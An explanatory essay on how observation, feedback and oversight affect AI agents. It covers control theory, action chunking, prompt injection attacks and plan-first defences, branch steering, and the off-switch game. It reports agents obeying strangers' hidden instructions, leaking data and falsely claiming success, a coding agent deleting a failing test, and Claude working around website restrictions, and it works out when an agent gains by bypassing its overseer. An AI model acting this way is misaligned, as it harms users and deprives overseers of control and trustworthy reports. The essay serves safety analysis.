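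A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit. If a process behaves like this simple model and the agent's actions are strong enough, one rating per message could provide enough information to control it, as long as its errors grow by less than a factor of two between messages. The process could be a queue of support requests or the mood of the person giving the ratings.

### Why limiting bits does not reliably limit harm

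A developer could in principle set the rate too low for an agent to keep steering someone's mood. But the same limit would stop the agent from managing anything equally unstable that depends on the same reports, including things the developer wants managed. It also wouldn't prevent harm that takes only one well-chosen message.

A very small amount of information can be enough for that kind of harm. Williams and colleagues' model learned to pick out the 2% of simulated users whom it could exploit. An accurate label for whether each user belongs to this group carries only 0.14 bits per user on average, because the answer is nearly always no. In the two-item example, where item Y shifts the tastes of half the users, one bit per user was enough for the recommender to go from shifting nobody's tastes to shifting the tastes of everyone it could.

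Harmless information often takes far more bits than harmful information. If the clinic has 30 appointment slots a day and each is equally likely to be free or taken, the agent needs 30 bits to know which ones it can offer. A limit of one bit per patient could keep most of the calendar from the agent and still let it learn which patients are easy to frighten (author's own calculation). Developers who want to withhold information therefore have to decide which facts the agent should not have, and check that it cannot infer them from the facts it does have.

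## When observing makes an agent worse

In most of the examples so far, an agent that lost an observation did its own job worse, and any benefit went to the people it might have manipulated. But some observations make an agent worse at its own job. Robots can do better when they look less often, and language models can do better when they cannot read their earlier answers. This is puzzling, because an agent could ignore any observation that doesn't help. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, the average score by its own estimates.

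### Why free information should not hurt

Suppose an agent has to choose an action $a$ and can first make an observation. Let $P(e)$ be the probability that the observation has the result $e$, and $U(a \mid e)$ the expected utility of the action given that result. An agent that does not look has to choose one action for every possible result, so the best it can expect is

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,U(a \mid e).$$

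An agent that looks can choose a different action for each result, and expects

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a \mid e).$$

After any result, the second agent can still take the action the first agent chose, and it will take a better action if one exists. So the second sum is never smaller than the first.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a horse-racing bet that wins or loses $1. A tipster offers a free forecast. Suppose the horse has an even chance and the tipster is right 70% of the time. Without the forecast, the bet is worth nothing on average. With it, the agent bets only when the tipster predicts a win, which is half the time, and gains an average of 40 cents per bet, or 20 cents per race. A tipster who was wrong 70% of the time would be just as valuable, because the agent could bet when he predicted a loss. But an agent that mistook this second tipster for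 the first would lose an average of 20 cents per race by following his forecasts (author's own calculation).

The proof assumes that the agent gives up nothing by looking, and that looking does not change the facts or the payoffs. It also assumes that the agent draws the right conclusions from what it sees and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. If looking makes an agent worse off on average, at least one of these assumptions must be false. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which looking changes the payoff. Someone who is about to read a crime novel would rather not learn who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the book.

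Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure. A clock has no markings and one hand, which may point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction down to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. The person looking can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the position is an odd number, or a similar ticket for even numbers. If the hand points to 53, her glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the "even" ticket seems to be worth 67 cents, and she buys it and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand points. She could avoid it by always choosing the middle position, but on Ahmed and Salow's account she cannot tell exactly which three positions her glance has left open. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this. The theorem can also fail for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities, as Bradley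 and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?*

Good's theorem is about the agent's own utility, which may conflict with other people's. In the two-item example, the recommender's average score rose from 10 clicks to 11 when it could see which users it could shift, but those users ended up worse off.

### Noise and delay

An agent that uses feedback to remove nearly all of a disturbance also copies nearly all of its sensor's error into the result. This happens because the sensitivity $S$ and the complementary sensitivity $T$, the factor by which sensor errors reach the result, add up to 1. In the environment that damps errors ($a = 0.9$), an agent that never looks has a typical error of 2.3σ, where σ is the size of a typical disturbance. With a sensor whose typical error is 3σ, an agent that treats each reading as exact and tries to cancel the whole error has a typical error of 2.9σ, which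 is worse than never looking. If it instead corrects by only a fifth of each reading, its typical error falls to 1.6σ (author's own calculation). So a noisy sensor makes an agent worse only if the agent trusts it too much. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves) extends Good's result to agents that update correctly on uncertain evidence.

Old information can do more damage than noisy information. Suppose an agent corrects its error $x$ with a gain of $g$, and nothing else disturbs it:

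$$x(t+1) = x(t) - g\,x(t).$$

With $g = 1.5$, an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and soon disappears. Now suppose the agent sees its error one step late:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - g\,x(t-1).$$

If the error is 1 in the first two steps, the same gain now produces errors of −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.6. The swings grow by about 22% per step on average, and the error settles only if the gain is below 1 (author's own calculation). People do the same in an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap before the water has had time to change. An agent that knew about the delay could avoid this by calculating its present error from the old reading and the correction it had made since.

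Feedback can amplify a disturbance even when the sensor is perfect. Suppose the result is the agent's setting plus a disturbance, and after each step the agent subtracts the full error from its setting. This cancels a constant disturbance after one step. But if the disturbance alternates between 1 and −1, each correction responds to the previous disturbance and adds to the next, so the result alternates between 2 and −2. If the disturbances are random and unrelated, the corrections make the typical error 41% larger (author's own calculation). The clinic's agent would make this mistake if it rewrote its reminders after every slow day.

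Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found the general rule in the 1940s while studying amplifiers. Let $\omega$ be the frequency of a disturbance, from 0 for a constant one to $\pi$ for one that reverses at every step. If the agent needs at least one step to respond, the loop as a whole is stable and the controller is stable by itself, then

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} \log_2 |S(\omega)|\,d\omega = \sum_k \log_2 |p_k|.$$

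The $p_k$ are the factors, all above 1, by which the environment's unstable parts grow at each step without feedback. If there are none, the right-hand side is 0, so the logarithm of the sensitivity averages to zero over all frequencies. A controller that halves the effect of some disturbances must therefore amplify others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. Instability raises the average above zero. When $a$ is 1.1, the average is $\log_2 1.1$, or about 0.14, the same number as the minimum data rate in bits per step.

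Bode's rule is compatible with Good's theorem because a well-informed agent can choose which frequencies to amplify. It can suppress the slow disturbances it expects and accept amplification at frequencies where disturbances are weak. If the disturbances have no pattern, it can leave its setting unchanged.

### Learning the wrong cue

An agent that learns by imitation may observe a scene accurately but mistake an effect of an action for its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagined training two self-driving systems on recordings of a human driver. One system sees the whole scene, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other has the dashboard covered, so it has to learn when to brake from the road. The first can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, so it may learn to brake because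 the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may fail to stop for a pedestrian.

The researchers found the same problem in video games when they added the player's previous action to the screen image. The extra information helped imitators predict what the expert would do but made them worse at playing. Covering the dashboard works only if someone already knows that the light is misleading, so the researchers learned a policy for each guess about which observations matter, then found the right guess by asking an expert or letting the system play.

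### Robots that act before they look again

In the REACT experiments, robots did better at ordinary tasks when they carried out 50 movements between observations than when they carried out 10. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains when this open-loop method, called action chunking, helps a robot that learns by imitation. Good demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain little about how to recover from one. If the robot drifts slightly, it may react wrongly and drift further, into situations the recordings cover even less. Zhang and colleagues note that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in an environment that damps errors by itself.

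A simple example shows how looking less often can stop this. Suppose an error shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step on its own, so the demonstrator leaves small errors alone. The robot has wrongly learned to push in the direction of the error, by 0.3 of the error's size. If it looks at every step, its error grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 each time and is about 83 million times larger after 100 steps.

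Now suppose the robot plans a chunk of actions after each look, and wrongly thinks that its environment leaves only 0.5 of an error at each step. Counting its own push, it therefore expects the error to shrink to 0.8 of its size at each step, and plans smaller and smaller pushes. If it runs 20 of these actions before it looks again, the real error falls to 45% of its size at the last look. With chunks of 10, the error would still grow by 7% per chunk (author's own calculation).

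Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the environment damps errors and that the robot's policy would be stable in the robot's model of the environment. Long enough chunks then keep the robot's total error within a fixed multiple of its error on the demonstrator's path, however long the task lasts. The chunks usually don't have to be very long, but the robot must carry out each one in full before looking again. Planning a chunk and looking again after its first action does not give this protection.

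The method fails when the environment amplifies errors. In the worst case, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can prevent those errors from growing exponentially. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random pushes to some of the demonstrator's movements, so that the recordings show how to recover. Many robot arms avoid the problem because a fast low-level controller keeps moving the arm to the commanded position. The software that chooses the positions can observe rarely because this controller observes all the time.

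Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that a robot can get most of this benefit without committing to a chunk. On 90 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, robots that chose every action from the current camera image succeeded 68.9% of the time, and robots that used chunks succeeded 89.2% of the time. Robots that chose a new action at every step, but used an image from several steps earlier, did best, at 94.0%.

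Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why an old image can be more useful than a new one. First, human demonstrators often pause, for instance when they reach the drawer's handle. The scene looks the same throughout the pause, so a robot that sees only the current image cannot tell when to move again. Second, the robot has had less time to drift when an old image is taken, so that image looks more like the demonstrations.

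Chunks were still better for some tasks. When hanging up a tool, the robot succeeded 28.0% of the time with current images, 51.6% with old ones and 75.2% with chunks. Lazzati and colleagues think chunks help here because the robot's actions come from images of many different ages, so errors in one prediction matter less. When they chose the image's age at random for each action, the success rate was 71.8%, close to the result with chunks.

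By Good's theorem, an ideal robot would do at least as well with the whole series of images as with any one of them. Lazzati and colleagues report that, in practice, robots given their full history typically do very poorly. They suggest that there are too many possible histories for a robot to learn what to do in each from a limited number of demonstrations.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

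Language models usually receive their full history, including their own earlier answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how this affects them with a very easy task. The model has a list that gives a number for each of many common words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

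To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They then checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, counting an update as correct even if the starting total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Larger models handled long histories better, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but larger models also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Removing the earlier answers reduced the problem, while instructing the model to check its work did not fully solve it.

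Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. They had learned through rewards for success, and their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six without it, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

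Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that a model without reasoning can depend on its own record even when the record is wrong. Qwen3-8B had to number a long series of entries as it processed them. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in its history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put the correct count before each new message, the model returned to the right number in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

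The model also lost count in all 20 runs when Serval put an irrelevant passage before every entry, although its work on the individual entries hardly changed. In a later experiment with such passages, 15 of 20 runs contained counting errors, but none did when each message included an exact reminder of the count. So a developer may be able to correct a model's record by adding one reliable observation, without hiding anything.

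Other developers remove parts of the history. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a method that deletes some of an agent's old reasoning but keeps its actions and observations. On 260 tasks, this raised the average reward slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and cut the text the model had to read by about a quarter. The method's developers think an agent can do without old reasoning once its conclusions are stored somewhere more reliable, such as a file or a tool's output. But files can also preserve mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make a small early error, such as leaving a filter out of a database query, and then reuse the faulty table as if it were correct.

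Deciding what to do with the record of a failed attempt is harder, because the record may prevent an agent from repeating a mistake or may distract it after circumstances have changed. *When to Forget* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes restarting an agent from the same point with the record kept, shortened or removed, and comparing how well it does. This directly tests whether an observation helps a particular agent, which Good's theorem cannot settle for agents that are not ideal.

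### Text that carries instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. An ideal agent would treat a sentence such as "send me tomorrow's patient list" as evidence that somebody wants the list, but a language model may obey it. Good's theorem doesn't rule out harm here, because the text changes what the agent is trying to do.

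In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a computer. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive commands. One disabled its email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Agents also reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so an agent's own report could be another misleading observation.

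Developers can train models to resist hidden instructions, or filter the text first, but neither method guarantees anything. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrustworthy. If a clinic used it to answer patients' emails, it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and when.
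2. The program runs and fetches an email. If it needs to find something in the text, such as the date a patient wants, it passes the email to a second model that cannot use any tools.
3. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It can block an action that breaks a rule, such as sending private records to an outside address.

An instruction hidden in the email never reaches the planner, so it cannot add a step to the program. The system still uses feedback as it runs. The program can act differently depending on what the second model finds, but only in ways the planner wrote in advance.

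Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested this protection in systems where one agent hands out work to several others. They tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

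The remaining attacks worked because one agent passed on data that another agent read as instructions. In a demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Someone had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the text as data. But the coordinating agent put its summary into a request to a third agent, which read the whole request as instructions and emailed the data to the attacker. No attack succeeded after Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents send instructions and data to one another through separate channels.

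### The tasks that a fixed plan loses

This security makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separating instructions from data between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

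Most of the failures occurred because the agent had committed to a program before it saw any data. Sometimes a tool's answer showed that the task needed an extra step, which an ordinary agent could have added. In other cases, an agent that could not find records for the right machine or dates returned records for different ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. The planner can avoid some of these failures by anticipating them, which may be why stronger models lose less.

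Planning ahead is much harder when an agent uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A window may open in an unexpected place, or a website may show a cookie notice first. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with many checks, such as whether a cookie notice was visible, and a different action for each result. The average program had about 40 branches, and roughly half of its steps were alternatives that never ran.

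Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but this counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the test's tasks when it could watch the screen and plan as it went. With the plan fixed in advance, the system solved 31 of these on the first attempt (28.4%) and 62 within five attempts (56.9%). A user would need a way to pick a plan that works, and running a bad one first could do damage that a later attempt could not undo.

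They also report that the design improved a smaller model's performance by up to 19%, but that figure compares the best of three attempts with the model's ordinary result. On the 339 tasks that a program could mark, the small model solved 60 by itself. The plan-first version solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 when given three attempts (author's calculation from the reported rates).

### What an attacker can still do

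An attacker who cannot add a step to the program may still influence which of its steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many of their programs check for a cookie notice and click on it, so the researchers made an advertisement that looked like one. The agent clicked on the advertisement and went to a website the attacker had chosen, even though the planner had never read a hostile instruction and the program had worked as written.

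Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. One compared the picture on the screen with the web page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to check whether the click made sense. Attackers could get past both, in one case by changing an advertisement's pixels so that the model misread the screen. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate clicks.

The clinic would have the same problem if its program freed an appointment whenever a patient cancelled. An attacker could write an email that made the second model report a cancellation for somebody else. CaMeL's rules about data might stop this, for example by requiring the email to come from that patient's own address. Such rules are easier to write for a tool that cancels appointments than for a click, whose effect depends on what is on the screen. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's rules are also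 "temporally local", which makes it hard to limit a whole sequence of actions, for example to five cancellations a day.

A fixed plan therefore protects an agent best when the planner can foresee what the task requires and every branch would be acceptable even if an attacker chose it. If one branch could cause serious harm, someone needs to check the facts that would trigger it.

### Threats that nobody can hear

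In all these cases, a perfect reasoner with fixed goals could have used the information safely. But observing can make even such a reasoner worse off when other people change their behaviour because they know it is watching. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone may be better off unable to receive messages, because threatening a person who cannot hear the threat is pointless.

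Suppose an extortionist can demand $500 from the clinic's agent and threaten to wipe the calendar if it refuses. Losing the calendar would cost the clinic $2,000. Wiping it would cost the extortionist $300 in effort and risk, but to protect his reputation, he always carries out his threats. The table shows what each side gains or loses.

| Situation | Clinic | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the threat, and pays | −$500 | +$500 |
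| The agent cannot read it, and the extortionist threatens anyway | −$2,000 | −$300 |
| The extortionist knows the agent cannot read it, and does nothing | $0 | $0 |

An agent that reads its messages will pay, because $500 is less than $2,000. An extortionist who knows this will make the threat. If he knows that the agent cannot read it, he has nothing to gain and could lose $300, so he leaves the clinic alone. Being able to read the message therefore costs the clinic $500. This breaks Good's assumption that looking does not change the facts, because the extortionist makes the threat only if the agent can read it. Once he has sent the threat, the agent is better off reading it, as the theorem implies.

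The protection depends on what the extortionist believes. If he thinks there is a probability $q$ that the agent cannot read his message, he expects to gain $500(1-q) - 300q$ dollars by sending it, so he will make the threat unless $q$ is at least 62.5% (author's own calculation). An agent that secretly ignores its messages gets the worst result in the table. A policy of never paying would work as well as being unable to read, but only if the extortionist believed that the agent would keep to it after the threat arrived. It may be easier to convince him that the agent has no inbox.

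The same reasoning applies to bargaining. If a purchasing agent can make only one offer and can receive only a yes or no in reply, the seller gains nothing by holding out and will accept any price that is better than no sale.

Schwarz gives an example in which the other party only has to predict whether the agent will look. A reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she expected the agent to look out of the window before choosing a box, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box. The agent thinks each prediction equally likely. If it chooses without looking, it takes the white box and expects to gain $1. If it looks, it will conclude that she probably predicted this, and take the black box. But before it decides whether to look, it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the black box contains anything, so it expects to gain 50 cents from looking. This calculation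 uses causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice would cause and treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. By its own estimate, the agent does better if it doesn't look, even though what it would see outside has nothing to do with the money.

An agent that cannot receive messages also misses useful ones. The clinic's agent would not see a genuine warning that its reminders were going to the wrong patients, and its manager could not use the same inbox to tell it to stop. To keep the benefit without these drawbacks, the clinic would need a separate channel for the manager that no extortionist could use.

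## Who corrects an agent that cannot see

Orders to stop and complaints are both observations. If the clinic cuts its reminder agent off from people's reactions, the agent can no longer obey corrections it would have to read. Anyone who wants to withhold reactions therefore has to say who will correct the agent, and how.

### What a refusal is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes what an agent gains by letting a person stop it. The agent aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can take a possible action immediately without asking her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the agent off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game in which chance determines the action's value and only the person knows that value.

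Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the person knows which value it has, she allows it when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20.

| Agent's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Her answer is worth 6 points to the agent, because the best it can do without her is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, with her choice as the free information. If $U$ is the action's value to her, the agent's incentive to defer is

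$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first term, 6 here, is what the agent gains by deferring instead of switching itself off. The second, 8 here, is what it gains by deferring instead of acting at once. The smaller term counts because the agent compares deferring with its best alternative. If the person always chooses correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

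The agent gains from waiting only because the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning switched the agent off 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, which is worse than doing nothing. An agent that regards people's refusals as random interruptions therefore has no reason to allow them.

An agent that knows exactly what people want might still need correction, because a person may know a fact that it lacks. The clinic's agent could understand its manager's wishes perfectly and still remind patients of appointments with a doctor who called in sick that morning.

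### When deferring stops paying

People make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability $c$, whatever the action's value, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10c - 0.4 \times 20(1-c) = 14c - 8.$$

That is 4.6 if she is right 90% of the time. If she is right less than 57% of the time, the agent does better by switching itself off (author's own calculation). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

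An overconfident agent may bypass even a person with good judgment. Suppose the agent puts the chance that an action is good at 99% when it is really 60%. It expects 9.7 from acting at once and 8.9 from deferring to a person who is right 90% of the time, so it acts. Acting actually yields −2 on average, while deferring would yield 4.6. With these payoffs, any agent that is more than about 95% sure will bypass the person (author's own calculation). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with no doubt at all should defer only to a person who never errs.

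They also derive a formula that covers both problems, for an agent whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how closely her choices follow that value. $C$ is the event that she overrules the agent's own best guess. The first term is the benefit of her information, which grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second term is the value that would be lost if she overruled the agent at random.

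Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent's uncertainty should match what it really doesn't know. Making it as unsure as possible would not solve the problem, because an agent with too little confidence defers when it should act and achieves little. This loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the agent can learn about the action's value only from the person. An agent with another source might disable the switch, consult the source and decide for itself. Suppose the source is right 95% of the time and the person 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The agent expects 5.3 if it disables the switch and follows the source, but 5.1 if it follows the source and lets the person veto the action, because the person will sometimes stop a good one (author's own calculation). This is an argument for withholding some observations, since an agent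 that can find out less by itself gains more from being corrected.

### Correction that the agent never reads

A person can stop an agent without telling it anything. The clinic's mail system could hold each batch of reminders until the manager releases it. The agent would never learn which batches went out, but the manager would still decide what patients receive. A developer can therefore hide people's reactions from an agent while keeping a human veto over its actions.

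However, an agent that cannot see a refusal cannot learn from it. If the manager rejects a batch because the wording is cruel, the agent may propose the same wording the next day. If it does so every day and she misses one bad batch in ten, about three will get through in a month (author's own calculation). An agent that could read her first refusal might have changed the wording then. A veto is also crude, because the manager can only use it to block a message, not to have the agent send the same message in the morning.

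The usual answer is that the manager can correct the agent through the outer loop, but the manager's corrections can replace the agent's own feedback only if they work well enough.

### Whether the outer loop can keep up

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They separate whoever sets the goals from the system that carries them out, so the manager can be in control of the reminders even if the agent that writes them is blind. She needs four things:

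- She must be able to set goals and change them.
- She needs a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
- The system needs requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way.
- The goals of its parts must agree well enough with the overall goal.

The manager may have poor information about the results of the agent's actions. Chin and colleagues list signals that arrive late, lack detail or are distorted, and complaints can have all of these faults. If the agent upsets ten patients a week and one in twenty upset patients complains, the manager has a 60% chance of hearing no complaints in the first week and a 13% chance of hearing none in four weeks (author's own calculation). The number of bookings may be rising during the same period.

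An agent that reads replies could forward complaints to the manager, so if it can't see them, she may lose one way of learning about problems. But she could not fully rely on its reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real sessions, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Complaints should therefore also reach the manager by a route that bypasses the agent.

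How quickly the manager must respond depends on how fast errors grow and how often the agent acts. If errors grow by a tenth at each step, they become ten times larger in about 24 steps. That takes more than three weeks for an agent that acts once a day, so a weekly review would probably be enough, but only 24 minutes for an agent that acts every minute (author's own calculation). Even when errors do not build on one another, the harm adds up. If the agent sends 500 patients a day a reminder with the wrong address, and she finds out after three days, 1,500 patients have received one.

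Pauses like those Millidge proposes would give the manager more time, but not every agent can stop safely. A clinic can pause its reminders for an afternoon, but an agent that controls a vehicle or trades shares may do harm by stopping. A person has to approve each irreversible action beforehand, as in the off-switch game. Frequent reviews can also do damage if the results arrive late, because the manager may correct the same fault twice.

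She also needs enough capacity to respond, and Chin and colleagues include in this how often she can intervene. Reading 500 reminders at 30 seconds each takes over four hours, so ten such agents would require nearly 42 hours of reading a day (author's own calculation). She would have to check a sample or have another AI do the checking, and if she used an AI, her control would depend on how good it was. Chin and colleagues warn that many small disturbances can overwhelm a system that could handle any one of them.

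Suppose an agent sends appointment reminders, but some patients get the wrong date and others get a message in a language they can't read. If the agent's manager can only switch it off, she can stop these errors only by leaving everyone without a reminder. An agent that can't observe such errors won't fix them itself, so the less it observes, the more kinds of correction its manager must be able to make.

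### Loops rebuilt from blind parts

When the manager reads the results and changes the plan, she closes a feedback loop around the agent, and how much feedback this restores depends on how much information she passes back. In a reply to a commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley says that some systems are more closed than others because they receive more information and use it more extensively. A manager who rewrites the instructions once a month passes back very little, while a script that pastes every patient's reply into the agent's next prompt passes back nearly everything the developer meant to withhold.

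Even a person can accidentally recreate the dangerous part of the loop. For example, the manager might ask a blind agent for ten different drafts each week, send each to some of the patients, and keep the one that fills the most slots. If each draft has a one in ten chance of using guilt, and guilt works best, there is a 65% chance that she picks a guilt-inducing draft in the first week and an 88% chance that she has picked at least one by the end of the second (author's own calculation). The agent never sees a reaction and doesn't intend to make anyone feel guilty, but the manager's choices select for guilt as a training loop would have. She can prevent this by reading the drafts and rejecting the manipulative ones, but not by looking only at bookings.

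A chain of programs can also feed the results of an agent's actions back to it without a person's involvement, like Worley's advertisement writer and sales counter. At the clinic, one program might summarise the inbox and another turn the summary into instructions for the agent. A developer who checked each program separately would miss this loop, so they have to trace the whole path from one message to the next.

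The clinic could keep such a path open for corrections but limit the information it carries. For example, the program that reads the inbox might be able to report only one of four things about each patient, which is at most two bits: no problem, wrong contact details, a request to stop, or a request for a call from staff. The agent could then obey a request to stop without learning how angry or frightened the patient was. It could still learn something about people's reactions by comparing how many patients asked it to stop after each wording, so the developer would also need to keep those counts out of its reward.

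### When an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle

In the off-switch game, the agent obeys because its goal is to get what the person wants. An agent that scores 10 for every completed action, whether or not the action is good for the person, has an incentive to bypass her. If she would allow 60% of its actions, its expected score per action is 6 if it asks and 10 if it bypasses her (author's own calculation). Letting this agent see a refusal shows it which route is closed, which may help it look for another.

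Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that, during tests and internal use, its model Claude took actions on real websites that the company had not intended, including reaching restricted data and submitting a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

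These cases show that an agent may see a restriction and carry on regardless, but not that seeing the restriction caused the behaviour, because nobody ran the same tasks with a copy of Claude that could not observe it. Such a copy might have given up, repeated the forbidden action, or followed a plan that already included another route. The drive to finish the task could have come from training, from the instructions or from a misunderstanding of what the restriction was for. An agent can also submit a form that it should have left alone without having seen any refusal.

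The report also gives no rate of incidents. It does not disclose how many Anthropic found or how many transcripts the company reviewed, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Its list of unintended actions would also leave out cases in which Claude met a restriction and stopped. Zhang's study does give a rate for coding agents, which seriously evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. But that study did not compare agents with and without feedback either.

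Tests may also be a poor guide to how agents treat restrictions elsewhere. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing did change its performance, and correct and incorrect descriptions had substantial effects in opposite directions. This suggests that an agent's response to a restriction depends partly on how it interprets the situation, so developers may be able to improve obedience by explaining the restriction.

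But changing what a model observes does not always help. When Anthropic edited the record of an earlier cybersecurity incident to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, the model still took offensive actions.

The October cases are better evidence about the outer loop, which was slow. A review of transcripts that began in July uncovered most of them. According to a White House statement quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, after the activity had stopped. People who read transcripts afterwards can change the next version of an agent but cannot withdraw a form it has already submitted.

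Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably. Rijo reports that the tools blocked every case the company described, although the company already knew about those cases. The suspension stops Claude from both reading real websites and submitting anything to them. If the incidents stop, that will not show that an agent is safer when it can act but cannot see the results. The monitoring tools would let Claude keep its observations and let the company intervene before an action takes effect.
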